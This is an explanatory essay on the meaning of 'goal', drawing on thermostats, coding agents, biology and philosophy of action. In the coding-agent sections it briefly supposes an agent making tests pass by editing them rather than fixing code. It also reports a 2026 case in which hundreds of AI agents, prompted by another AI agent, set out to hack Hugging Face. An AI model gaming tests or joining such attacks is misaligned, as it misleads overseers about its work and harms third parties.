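# What a Goal Is: World-States, Thoughts, Mechanism and Information Flow in AI Agents

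## What the word "goal" can refer to

A goal is, roughly, what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to bring about. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists use the word sometimes for a condition of the world, sometimes for a state inside the system, and sometimes for the job that somebody built the system to do. These differences matter in practice for AI because, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) observes, people predict what a complex agent will do largely by attributing goals to it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. It treats a precise definition of "goal" as something that mathematicians have yet to supply.

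### A thermostat with a lamp beside it

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C in a room that is at 17 °C. A lamp next to the sensor warms it by three degrees, so the sensor reads 20 °C and the heating stays off. What is the thermostat's goal?

The person in the room would probably say the goal is a room at 20 °C, and that the thermostat is failing to achieve it. But the goal could also be a reading of 20 °C, in which case the thermostat is succeeding. It could be the dial setting, since the number 20 appears there, or the control loop, the arrangement of sensor and switch that makes the device behave as if it were pursuing something. Or it may be the occupant's comfort, which is why someone bought the thermostat. Two people can argue about "the goal" for a long time while each means a different one of these five things.

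The room at 20 °C is a *target outcome*, meaning the state of affairs or course of events that a system aims at, whether or not it ever comes about. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) mentions the salmon whose home stream has dried up, which still has a goal even though there is nothing left for it to reach. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates "transient" goals, which a system reaches and then sets aside, from "invariant" goals, which it has to keep satisfying. For example, an autonomous car has a transient goal of reaching its destination and an invariant goal of staying safe the whole way. A thermostat's target outcome is also invariant. A target outcome can also be a sequence of events. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), a goal is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen, and it can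 require an agent to achieve one thing before another.

The dial setting is a *goal representation*, an inner state that specifies a target outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Turning the dial to 23 switches the heating on, although nothing about the room has changed. Any representation has a *content*, which is what it is about, and a *vehicle*, which is the physical state that carries it. The vehicle is the angle of a dial in an old thermostat and a few bits in a chip in a newer one, but the content can be the same in both. The content can be hard to determine. The dial could specify 20 °C in the room or 20 °C at the sensor, and the difference did not matter until the lamp made the two temperatures diverge.

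The control loop is the *mechanism*, the parts and causal steps that produce the system's behaviour. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a simple thermostat that turns the heat off when the temperature is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the temperature is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. That description specifies a *policy*, a rule that gives an agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every situation. It doesn't specify the mechanism, since a metal strip that bends with heat and a microprocessor could both follow the same policy.

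The reading is part of the system's *information flow*, meaning which variables carry information about which others, and which of them affect the system's actions. Normally the air warms or cools the sensor, and the sensor controls the switch. The lamp also heats the sensor, so the switch responds to the combined effect of the air and the lamp. If the lamp stays on, McCarthy's thermostat will hold the room between about 16 and 18 °C all winter, and somebody who watched only the room might conclude that the device aims at 17 °C.

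A system's *purpose* is what its makers designed it to do, or what training or natural selection shaped it to do. The thermostat's purpose is comfort. A system need not represent its purpose internally, and a thermostat has no representation of comfort. Knowing a system's purpose can still be a good way to predict its behaviour. For example, people can usually work out when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or integrated circuits. McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

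In that article, McCarthy gave a real example similar to the lamp. He quoted an electric blanket's instructions not to leave the control on a radiator, because it would then "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. He thought the manufacturer could have dropped the quotation marks. In the 1979 paper he had given the thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On that description, the lamp gives the thermostat a false belief without changing its goal.

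McCarthy defended this way of talking partly because it helps with repair. A technician can diagnose a false belief first, then examine only enough of the machine to find how it represents the belief and what mechanism caused it. The diagnosis can also rule out a false belief. When the upstairs of his house overheated, he wondered which thermostat had the temperature wrong, but neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve. He admitted that nobody needs beliefs or goals to understand a thermostat, and he did not assume that the machine contains sentences corresponding to them. His "goal" is therefore a target outcome that an observer ascribes to the device, whether or not the device represents it internally.

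### A coding agent and a bug

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) formally defines a *language model* as something that takes in text and returns a probability distribution over possible replies, from which a program draws one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) takes the classical definition of an agent from Russell and Norvig's textbook: anything that can perceive its environment and intervene in it, which includes a thermostat. A language model becomes an agent when it gets tools. It writes text in a prescribed format that names an action, such as running a program. Software called the *harness* carries out the action and puts the result into the model's next input, and the model writes again. A *language-model agent* is this loop of model, harness and tools, and a *coding agent* is one whose tools let it read and write files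 and run programs.

A popular short definition, which the same paper credits to Willison, is that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This definition doesn't specify what sort of thing the goal is. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats the goal as something that conditions a particular run, as the environment does, and not as an internal component of the agent.

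When someone tells a coding agent to fix a bug, "goal" can refer to correct code, passing tests, the agent's belief that the tests pass, or the sentence "I will fix the bug" in the agent's reasoning. Tests can pass even when the code is wrong, because they check only the cases their author thought of, and because an agent that can write files may be able to make a failing test pass by editing it. The agent's belief that the tests pass can be false, for instance if the agent has read the output of an earlier run. The sentence "I will fix the bug" is part of the agent's *written reasoning*, also called its chain of thought, which is the text a language model produces before its answer or action. The model can write the sentence and then do something else, or fix the bug without writing it.

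Here, correct code corresponds to the warm room and the test results to the sensor reading. The agent's belief about the code describes its current state, while a goal representation specifies the state to be achieved, though the two are easy to confuse. A wall thermometer's reading is equivalent to the belief, but the thermometer does not regulate the temperature.

A coding agent's goal representation could be the instruction in its input or some pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports evidence about activations from a simpler task, in which an agent had to cross a grid to a goal and ignore objects that resembled possible goals. The researchers recovered rough maps of where the agent and the goal were from the model's activations, along with some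 information about the actions the agent appeared to be planning. Many of the agent's apparently poor choices were consistent with a mistaken map. Whether such a map counts as a goal representation depends on whether it influences what the agent does, and recovering the map does not show that by itself.

The technical literature also uses "goal" for two scoring rules. The first, a *reward function*, assigns a number to each step of an agent's experience, and developers use it to train the agent or to define its task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a function from the current state and action to a number, and gives correct answers and correct formatting as typical grounds for reward. For the bug, it might return 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise, so it would score passing tests regardless of what the developers hoped for. Training with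 a reward function doesn't guarantee that the finished model contains a copy of it.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the numbers mean nothing by themselves, because doubling every utility and adding five gives a function that expresses the same preferences.

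*Math for AI safety* argues against the view that an AI agent's goal belongs solely to its human operator. It says that attributing goals to AI agents increasingly helps to predict them, and that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. It also cites a case from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not from any human. This case counts against the idea that every goal can be traced to an operator, but it does not establish what the goal consisted of inside those agents.

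### Goals in biology

Biologists faced the same ambiguity long before coding agents existed, and Okasha finds that they attribute goals in three separate contexts. Much of the argument is over the term *goal-directed*. In the broad sense, behaviour is goal-directed if we can explain or predict it well by citing an outcome it aims at.

In a mid-twentieth-century debate about the apparent purposefulness of living things, the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel applied the term "goal-directed" to processes that don't require a mind. Mayr's example was a bacterium's movement towards oxygen, and Nagel's was the regulation of water in human blood.

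Researchers on animal cognition call behaviour goal-directed only if it results from the animal's mental representation of a goal. A rat working its way out of a maze may qualify, but an insect flying towards a light does not, although Mayr and Nagel would have counted it.

Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent whose overall goal is to survive and reproduce. They may write that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha says clearly that the bee does not really want anything. "Goal" here means the behaviour's evolutionary function, which is its purpose in the same sense that providing comfort is the thermostat's purpose.

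In each context he asks whether the attributions state objective facts, reflect a human habit of seeing minds everywhere, or are only useful for research, and he reaches a different answer each time. He doubts that all the processes discussed in the mid-century debate form a natural kind, unless they turn out to share something internal, most plausibly a representation of the end state. He thinks some animals probably do act from mental representations, but warns that appearances can mislead. *Portia* spiders seem to plan detours around obstacles when they hunt, but experiments show them following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view. He defends evolutionary talk of goals as useful, so long as the organism's traits mostly serve a single end. He calls all of these answers provisional.

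### Outcome or state of mind

Writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, commonly defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. Read literally, this definition puts the goal outside the agent. A thermostat's goal is a warm room, a coding agent's goal is a repaired program, and whatever happens inside either of them is part of how it pursues the goal. An agent could then have a goal without representing it, if its policy reliably moves its surroundings towards some state. This definition is appealing because the outcomes an agent brings about are what affect everyone else.

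Abel and Ho give the rival answer, which they consider standard in both cognitive science and computer science. They define goals as cognitive states that combine with knowledge of the world to organise behaviour. On this view, the goal is inside the agent and is about a state of the world. The view is attractive because it explains how someone who learns a new fact can change course while keeping the same goal. The thermostat's goal would be at best its dial setting, and even that may not count, because it doesn't combine with any knowledge of the world.

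Researchers who try to detect goals in AI systems divide in a similar way. Some estimate goal-directedness from behaviour, and others probe the system's internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that the first method rests on prior assumptions about how to formalise goals and agents, and the second on prior assumptions about what internal states mean. The lamp example shows both kinds of assumption. Anyone who identifies the thermostat's goal with an outcome has to explain why that outcome is 20 °C when the room settles around 17. If the goal is instead the dial setting, they have to explain what makes that setting about the room, since the only temperature that reaches the switch is the sensor's.

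## Goals as outcomes that behaviour tends towards

In winter, a thermostat brings a room to about 20 °C whether the room starts at 12 °C or 25 °C, and does so again after somebody opens a window. Several philosophers have argued that a goal is just this kind of outcome, a configuration of a system and its surroundings that the system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. On their view, one can identify a system's goal by watching what it keeps returning to, without looking for a representation inside it or asking what its designer wanted.

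### Persistence and plasticity

The view took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, the period of homing missiles and of a 1943 cybernetics paper that linked purpose to negative feedback. Its main philosophical statements include Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) explains that they rely on two properties of behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if the system compensates when something threatens to prevent the outcome. *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), also by Tugby, gives the example of a falcon that heads towards nearby prey from wherever it starts in a field and adjusts its flight when the prey moves.

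Braithwaite mainly emphasised plasticity. He used "different starting positions" to mean different environmental conditions, not merely different places in one environment. Sommerhoff defined adaptation by what the system would have done in other circumstances.

Nagel gave a more formal version, in which some parts of a system S affect whether S is in a state G. A *primary variation* is a change in one of these parts that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. S is directed towards G if, whenever a primary variation occurs, the other parts change in ways that keep S in G or bring it back. Changes in the environment can also be a source of variation. The more variations S can compensate for, the more strongly it is directed towards G.

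Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates this with a simplified version of Nagel's example, the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. When the animal drinks a lot, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster and the muscles release it more slowly, until the level is back near 90%.

This account was attractive because it doesn't mention a mind, so it covers the kidney, the missile and the falcon alike. The present arrangement of the parts causes the behaviour, so the outcome doesn't have to cause it backwards in time. An experimenter can test for persistence and plasticity by putting a system in different situations, without knowing how it works inside. The goal also doesn't depend on the designer's intentions. Tugby cites an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 paper, in which a weapon could persistently pursue, by varied routes, people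 its designer never meant to harm.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), reached a similar view by asking what a program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. His program computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the current estimate halfway through, the next steps correct for the change and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls from the building site at night, the builders put up new ones the next day.

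Flint defines an *optimizing system* as a physically closed system that tends to evolve from a broad *basin of attraction* towards a small *target configuration set*, despite *perturbations* along the way. The system includes whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

Formally, let X be the set of all configurations the system could be in. Let B, the basin, be a set of configurations in X, and let T, the target set, be a much smaller set inside B. The system is an optimizing system with target T if:

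- from any starting point in B, it tends to end up in T; and
- it still tends towards T after any perturbation within some range P.

The second condition largely follows from the first, since a system that is still in B after a perturbation is at another starting point. Listing perturbations shows in which directions B is wide. Mathematicians would call T an attractor, as Flint acknowledges. He doesn't specify how much smaller T must be than B, and he treats optimization as a matter of degree.

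For a ball in a bowl, B contains the positions and speeds from which the ball will settle inside the bowl, and T is the ball at rest at the bottom. The system recovers from a push, but not if the ball goes over the rim or someone replaces it with a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the system now recovers from more perturbations. It also has new weaknesses, since a single flipped bit might disable the robot, and a flipped sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while it remains an optimizing system. The robot makes the system retargetable, whereas a microscopic change to a plain ball in a bowl generally won't send the ball somewhere else.

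A woodpecker hunting grubs is harder to describe this way. The system has to include the bird, the trees and the grubs. B contains the arrangements in which a healthy, hungry woodpecker has grubs within reach, and T contains those in which it has eaten one. If the bird doesn't find a grub where it first drills, it tries elsewhere. But it will be hungry again by the evening, so the system doesn't stay in T. Flint suggests that the definition could apply over a limited period, since everything eventually decays. The same restriction lets the woodpecker qualify over an afternoon.

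A tree qualifies more easily. T contains every arrangement in which the tree has grown to its maximum size, and B ranges from a seed in the ground to a large tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's eventual shape but not its tendency to grow, and a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. Flint argues that no part of the tree is the optimizer. Natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't make this tree grow, and the DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell. He sets aside whether optimization requires intention, and suspects that people ask this because they project a picture of their own minds onto other things.

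Flint classes the tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball as both. His definition captures goals only in Nagel's broad sense of the word.

### The equilibrium objection

A pendulum set swinging by the wind comes to rest at the bottom of its arc. It does so from either side and after any ordinary push, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Bedau thinks nobody would call the pendulum, or a marble in a bowl, goal-directed. He calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

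One reply is to accept these cases. Flint counts the ball as a weak optimizing system. *Defining optimization*, a web page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), also accepts that attractors are optimizers, but adds that agents are the more interesting kind. Tugby points out that Nagel could have replied similarly, since he already held that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The ball would be slightly goal-directed and a homing missile much more so.

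Nagel resisted this because he thought the label would then fit nearly every process. That seems too pessimistic about Flint's version, which excludes many systems. Billiard balls come to rest somewhere else if a player nudges one of them. A satellite knocked out of its orbit does not tend to return. A capped bottle keeps its water in but doesn't draw in water from outside, so the basin is no larger than the target.

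Bedau also objects that if any outcome a system tends towards counts as its goal, a faulty system would have the wrong goal. For example, the thermostat with a lamp beside its sensor would have a room at 17 °C as its goal.

Another reply is that goals depend on human interests, so a pendulum has no goal because nobody cares where it stops. Bedau finds this implausible, since undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest no one, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

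Nagel's own solution was to require more complexity. He proposed that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, in the sense that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Bedau works through several readings of this proposal and finds a counterexample to each:

- If the system merely needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing.
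- If it needs two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the requirement excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood.
- If the deflecting forces must be independent of the restoring forces, the requirement excludes most real goal-directed systems, because in a working system the two balance.

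Nagel later allowed for a balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau answers that shattering a bowl also destroys its ability to return the marble. Requiring a long, indirect chain of causes doesn't distinguish goal-directed systems either, because a pendulum whose length varied with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, Bedau's example, would still be a pendulum. Other philosophers require negative feedback, which pendulums lack, but Bedau expects this requirement to face the same difficulties.

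Bedau thinks the pendulum has no goal because its behaviour does nobody any good. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and a steam engine's users benefit from its steady speed. To test the idea, he imagines an animal that keeps its balance using a marble in a bowl-shaped organ. The marble rolls as it would in any bowl, but it now contributes to a goal because the animal is better off for it. Surrounding the marble with more machinery would not give it a goal, since a complicated solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. By "good for" something, Bedau means promoting its interests, which requires that it can be better or worse off in its own right. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex depends on water to continue.

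This handles the pendulum, but it gives up the purely descriptive account that made the view attractive. Bedau treats value as a necessary but not sufficient condition. He also allows that a system need not actually be of value, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. Even so, his condition seems to be wrong about the weapon that hunts unintended victims. Nobody benefits from these killings or intended them, yet anyone nearby would do well to treat them as the weapon's goal.

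### The empty mousehole

The philosopher Scheffler (1963) describes a cat waiting to catch a mouse at a mousehole with no mouse inside. The example is awkward for any account that identifies goals with the outcomes a system reaches, because the cat doesn't catch a mouse. Tugby quotes Nissen, who called Braithwaite's account a theory of "trial and success". In Flint's terms, if there are no other mice about, the cat is outside the basin for catching one. Okasha's salmon, whose home stream has dried up, is in the same position.

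An observer might point to other cats that have caught mice by crouching at holes. That works when some attempts have succeeded, but Tugby notes that scientists may search for an element that doesn't exist, and then there will never be a successful search to compare theirs with.

The usual response appeals to what would have happened. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have caught it, chasing it if necessary. Tugby thinks this counterfactual version is probably the best chance of defining goals without using any other notion of purpose, but shows how hard it is to state correctly.

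Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon, which the cat prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse. Philosophers raise the same difficulty with a wire fitted with a device that cuts the power whenever something touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it.

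One could stipulate that the cat's psychological and physical properties stay the same until the chase is over. This rules out the salmon case but not outside interference. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that regularly misses because unusual shadows disorientate it. Nothing about the bird has to change for it to miss, and killing its prey is still its goal.

Adding "if there are no obstacles" doesn't fix the definition, because nobody could list all the possible obstacles. If an obstacle is just anything that would prevent the catch, the definition reduces to the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Specifying "ideal conditions" has a similar flaw. In *Teleology*, Tugby discusses a dog that paws at a door to get out of a cave, but would stay inside if the door opened onto a deep freeze. To classify the freezing weather as non-ideal, we already have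 to know that the dog wanted to leave.

Another question is what makes the counterfactual true. If the cat would chase a mouse *because* catching one is its goal, the counterfactual depends on the goal and can't be used to define it. Tugby proposes that goal-directedness is a real, irreducible power of some systems, and that counterfactuals are evidence of it. Others look for a representation of the missing mouse inside the cat.

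Tugby does not claim to have proved that a counterfactual definition is impossible. His cases are a bigger problem for an exact definition than for everyday inference. Someone who wants to know what the cat is waiting for can release a mouse several times, with no salmon present, and see what happens.

### One behaviour, many outcomes

Defining goals as the outcomes that behaviour tends towards is difficult even when the behaviour succeeds, because the process reliably produces many outcomes and most of them don't look like goals. A woodpecker that gets its grub also leaves a hole in the bark, drops chips on the ground and reduces the number of grubs. Tugby quotes a similar example from the philosopher Feser, that the DNA of bears makes them large and furry, and so makes them good mascots for football teams.

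Flint's definition allows too many targets. If a system tends to end up in T, it also tends to end up in any larger set that contains T, and that set counts as a target too as long as it is still small compared with B. Choosing the smallest set won't solve the problem, because every configuration the woodpecker reaches has chips on the ground as well as a grub in the bird.

*Defining optimization* describes an extreme version of the worry, in which the exact outcome of any process counts as what the process was optimizing for. The page does not treat this as a serious challenge, but says a good definition should deal with it. Requiring a broad basin answers much of the worry, since a single run gives no reason to think the system would have reached the same outcome from other starting points.

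A better way to rule out the wood chips as a goal is to interfere with one outcome at a time. If someone takes the woodpecker's grub, it looks for another, but it doesn't replace the chips if someone sweeps them up. Persistence is always relative to a particular outcome, so a side effect that the system makes no effort to restore is not a goal.

By the same test, the outcome that the thermostat restores under the widest range of disturbances is the sensor reading. Moving the lamp closer or further away changes the temperature at which the room settles, but the sensor stays near 20 °C. Someone who holds the outcome view doesn't have to say that the goal is a room at 17 °C, but can't easily say that it is a room at 20 °C either. A coding agent could be tested similarly, by giving it tests that reject correct code and seeing whether it keeps the code correct or gets the tests to pass.

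This method needs an outcome that the system sometimes reaches, so it doesn't help much with the cat. Scheffler called the cat's case the "difficulty of multiple goals", because crouching at an empty hole is consistent with waiting for either a mouse or a bird. Counterfactuals add to the difficulty, because the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who sometimes cried at night while his parents slept through it. The crying alone doesn't settle whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby argues that if goals consist of patterns of behaviour, and the behaviour fits several goals equally well, there is no further fact for the parents to discover about which one the baby had.

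### Field theory

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) explain the persistence and plasticity of goal-directed systems by arguing that something larger than the system, which they call a *field*, directs it from outside. A homing torpedo, for example, travels inside the sound field that spreads from its target ship. If the torpedo veers off, it is still inside the field and can correct itself, which explains its persistence. It can also head for the ship from any starting point in the field, which explains its plasticity.

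The biological cases follow the same pattern. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, so that other beetles don't steal it. The internal mechanisms that turn a sunflower's head contain no information by themselves about where the sun is. In an embryo, chemical gradients that span many cells guide how each cell develops. These gradients are outside the cells but inside the embryo, so McShea and Babcock insist that "external" always means external to the thing being guided.

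McShea and Babcock also count a ball in a bowl, with gravity as its field, and a hurricane over warm water as goal-directed, but only to a very low degree because their structure is so simple. The beetle is more goal-directed because it has many levels of parts within parts and many control systems running side by side. McShea and Babcock can therefore rank systems without counting the disturbances each one can survive, and their ranking leaves room for cases between the ball and the beetle.

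Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, object that a system's surroundings do not direct its behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* lives on rotting food among bacteria, some nutritious and some harmful. Certain harmful bacteria smell like food, so the worm approaches them, but some worms learn from experience to avoid that smell and then move away from the same bacteria. Field theory can accommodate this learning, since McShea and Babcock give internal mechanisms a part in the behaviour. Still, the example shows that a field alone doesn't determine which way a system will go, and so cannot alone determine its goal.

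### The possibility of mistakes

Hill and colleagues consider an activity goal-directed if it can go right or wrong. It can happen too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or aim at the wrong thing. By that standard, a pendulum coming to rest is not goal-directed, because its motion cannot go wrong. They separate *being goal-directed* from *having a goal*, and try to describe the first without assuming intentions or any other particular mechanism, so that experiments can settle whether, say, a bird's song comes from a genetic programme or from learning.

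Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting, whose goal is to prevent dangerous blood loss. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect an injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that the injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, meaning something physical that indicates an object or event that may require action. Markers also save time. An animal that kept eating until nutrients reached its tissues would overeat for hours, so one of the signals that stops it is the stretching of its stomach.

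Because a marker is distinct from what it indicates, a system can respond correctly to the marker and still make a mistake. Platelets can meet the same amino acid sequence on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, and the resulting clot may block it. Mimicry works the same way, as when a Venus flytrap attracts a fly by giving off an odour that resembles food.

The philosophers Matthen and Levy raised an objection to Nagel's account in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system persistently attacks the body's own cells, so Nagel's account seems to imply that the immune system's goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, but the immune system has misidentified the body's cells because their markers are indistinguishable from those of an infection.

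The reply is convincing as biology, but it relies on more than behaviour. The platelets' response in the artery was not a mistake if we judge it only by what platelets respond to. It was a mistake because clotting is supposed to stop bleeding, and Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have such survival goals. A thermostat has no survival at stake. Its sensor reading works like a marker for the room's warmth, and the lamp makes that marker misleading, but the result is a mistake only if someone wanted the room warm.

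## Goals as mental states that represent an outcome

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky says that having a goal takes both persistence and some image or description of the wanted state. His example is Builder, an imaginary agent that makes towers out of toy blocks. If someone knocks its tower down, it builds another, and if someone takes its blocks, it takes them back. On Nagel's account, Builder's goal would be a standing tower. But in the chapter *Intentions*, Minsky points out that Builder only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, with no sense of where this leads. Before agreeing that Builder wants a tower, he would look inside it for something like a description of a tower. He considers it futile to ask whether a machine that meets both conditions "really" wants anything.

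### The argument from outcomes that never happen

Minsky's requirement puts at least part of a goal inside the agent. The main argument for this view starts from goals that nobody achieves. If an architect spends ten years drawing plans for a cathedral that nobody ever builds, something still has to explain the drawings.

1. Whatever explains an agent's behaviour must already exist when the agent acts.
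2. The outcome that the agent aims at does not exist yet, and may never exist.
3. So the outcome itself does not explain the behaviour, and some present state of the agent does.
4. That state is directed at the outcome because it represents it.

If the argument works, an agent that acts for a goal must contain a representation of that goal. The cat at the empty mousehole would have one, which would explain how it can wait for a mouse that isn't there.

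Some outcomes clearly never exist. Tugby uses this fact to answer an old complaint that explanations by purpose require the future to cause the present. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cut that never happens can't cause anything. Similarly, an architect whose cathedral gets built and one whose project runs out of money could do exactly the same things until the day the money runs out. The same explanation should cover both architects' drawings, so the cathedral shouldn't be what explains them, even when somebody builds it.

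The explanation for a behavior must already exist, but it can lie in the past. For example, a bird may build a nest because nests helped its ancestors. But natural selection affects today's bird only through what it left in the bird's body, so there is still a present state to find.

The step from a present state to a representation is much weaker. A fragile glass has a present disposition to break, although it may never break and contains no representation of breaking. Tugby bases his account of goals on powers, which are present dispositions of this kind. So a present state can be directed at an outcome that doesn't exist, without representing that outcome. To show that the architect has more than a disposition to draw, one has to point to behavior that a representation explains better. For example, if the local quarry closes, she redraws the walls in brick, and if she learns that the ground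 is marshy, she moves the site. One lasting representation of the cathedral, combined with whatever she learns, explains both changes.

Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) is the best-known defence of the view that goals are inner states. Woodfield called a theory *externalist* if it identifies goal-directed behaviour from its outward form alone, and *internalist*, like his own, if it has to mention processes inside the agent. As Okasha describes Woodfield's theory, the core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve a goal, and a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. A salmon whose stream has dried up is easy to describe this way, because its inner state survives the loss of the stream.

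Human behaviour gives some support to Woodfield's view. People often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up after one failure, so much of what they do is not persistent. Yet nearly every theorist counts deliberate human action as goal-directed. Okasha thinks the real reason is that such action comes from a mental representation of the goal, since its outward pattern has little in common with, say, the regulation of body temperature.

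Nagel objected that Woodfield's broader concept doesn't fit biology. He considered a tadpole's development into a frog a clear case of a goal-directed process, but the genetic material that guides it is nothing like a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that the resemblance is slight and suggests dropping the comparison. Cognitive scientists already accept that organisms contain unconscious representations. A system could have an inner state that represents the goal, compare it with its actual state, and change the actual state to match. Some animal behaviour works like this, but whether a tadpole's genes represent a frog is far more controversial. Woodfield's theory therefore suits people and probably some animals, but it can include tadpoles only by using "like wanting" so loosely that the phrase means very little.

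Nagel also objected to the related theory that a goal is encoded in a genetic program, because people judge that a process is goal-directed without ever seeing its program. People don't see representations either, so the same objection could be made to Woodfield's theory. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people can tell that it is, and this reply defends Woodfield's theory equally well.

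### Explaining an action without citing a cause

The argument also assumes that explaining an action means finding something that caused it. Alston (1986) calls this the dominant interpretation among English-language philosophers. On this interpretation, "she did it in order to get a drink" explains her action by a want she had beforehand, although it appears to refer to a future drink.

The philosopher Donald Davidson defended a causal account of acting for a goal by posing a challenge. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* (Speaks, 2004) gives the example of someone who wants to get to class on time, believes that getting up early will achieve this, and gets up early for some other reason. The want, the belief and the action are all present, so something further must connect them when a person gets up *in order to* be on time. Davidson said that this connection is causal and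 implied that nobody had a real alternative.

George Wilson tried to explain what connects a reason to an action without appealing to causation. On Speaks's reading, the connection comes from the content of an intention. A student who gets up in order to be on time for class intends that very movement to get him there on time. Because the intention is already about that particular movement, no causal link is needed to connect them. Speaks raises two difficulties. People do some things for their own sake, and it isn't obvious that they do them in order to achieve anything. Wilson also has to treat consciously directing a movement at an objective as basic, because he can't reduce it to beliefs and desires.

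In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), Scott Sehon says that we explain behaviour by citing the state of affairs towards which the agent was directing it, and that this form of explanation is irreducible. Walden, in a review of Sehon's *Teleological Realism*, takes the example of Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta because he wanted to find his father, Odysseus. Sehon denies that this "because" works the way it does in "the dam burst because the water rose". In his view, Telemachus's beliefs and desires are real and help us work out what his goal was, but they did not cause the journey.

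Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of a later book by Sehon, lists what he would consider in identifying an agent's goal without looking for a cause. The agent should have acted in ways appropriate to the goal, given her circumstances and what she knew. The goal should be of value to her. These facts should also support suitable counterfactuals, such as that she would have acted differently if the goal had required it.

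These tests can't always show which of two reasons someone acted on. Metapsychology's *Free Will and Action Explanation*, another review, gives the example of a man who deliberately pours coffee on his laptop while holding two beliefs, one of which would make the act malicious and the other benign. Whether the act was malicious seems to depend on which belief caused it. If both beliefs give him reason to behave the same way in every situation one might ask about, Sehon's counterfactuals won't distinguish them.

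A want and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose. Davidson therefore had to say that the want and belief must cause the movement "in the right way", and he admitted that he couldn't spell out what this meant. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate, in which one side has no causal account of such deviant cases and the other has trouble with counterfactual situations. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, suggests a middle position, that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal, but in a different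 sense from the explanations of physics.

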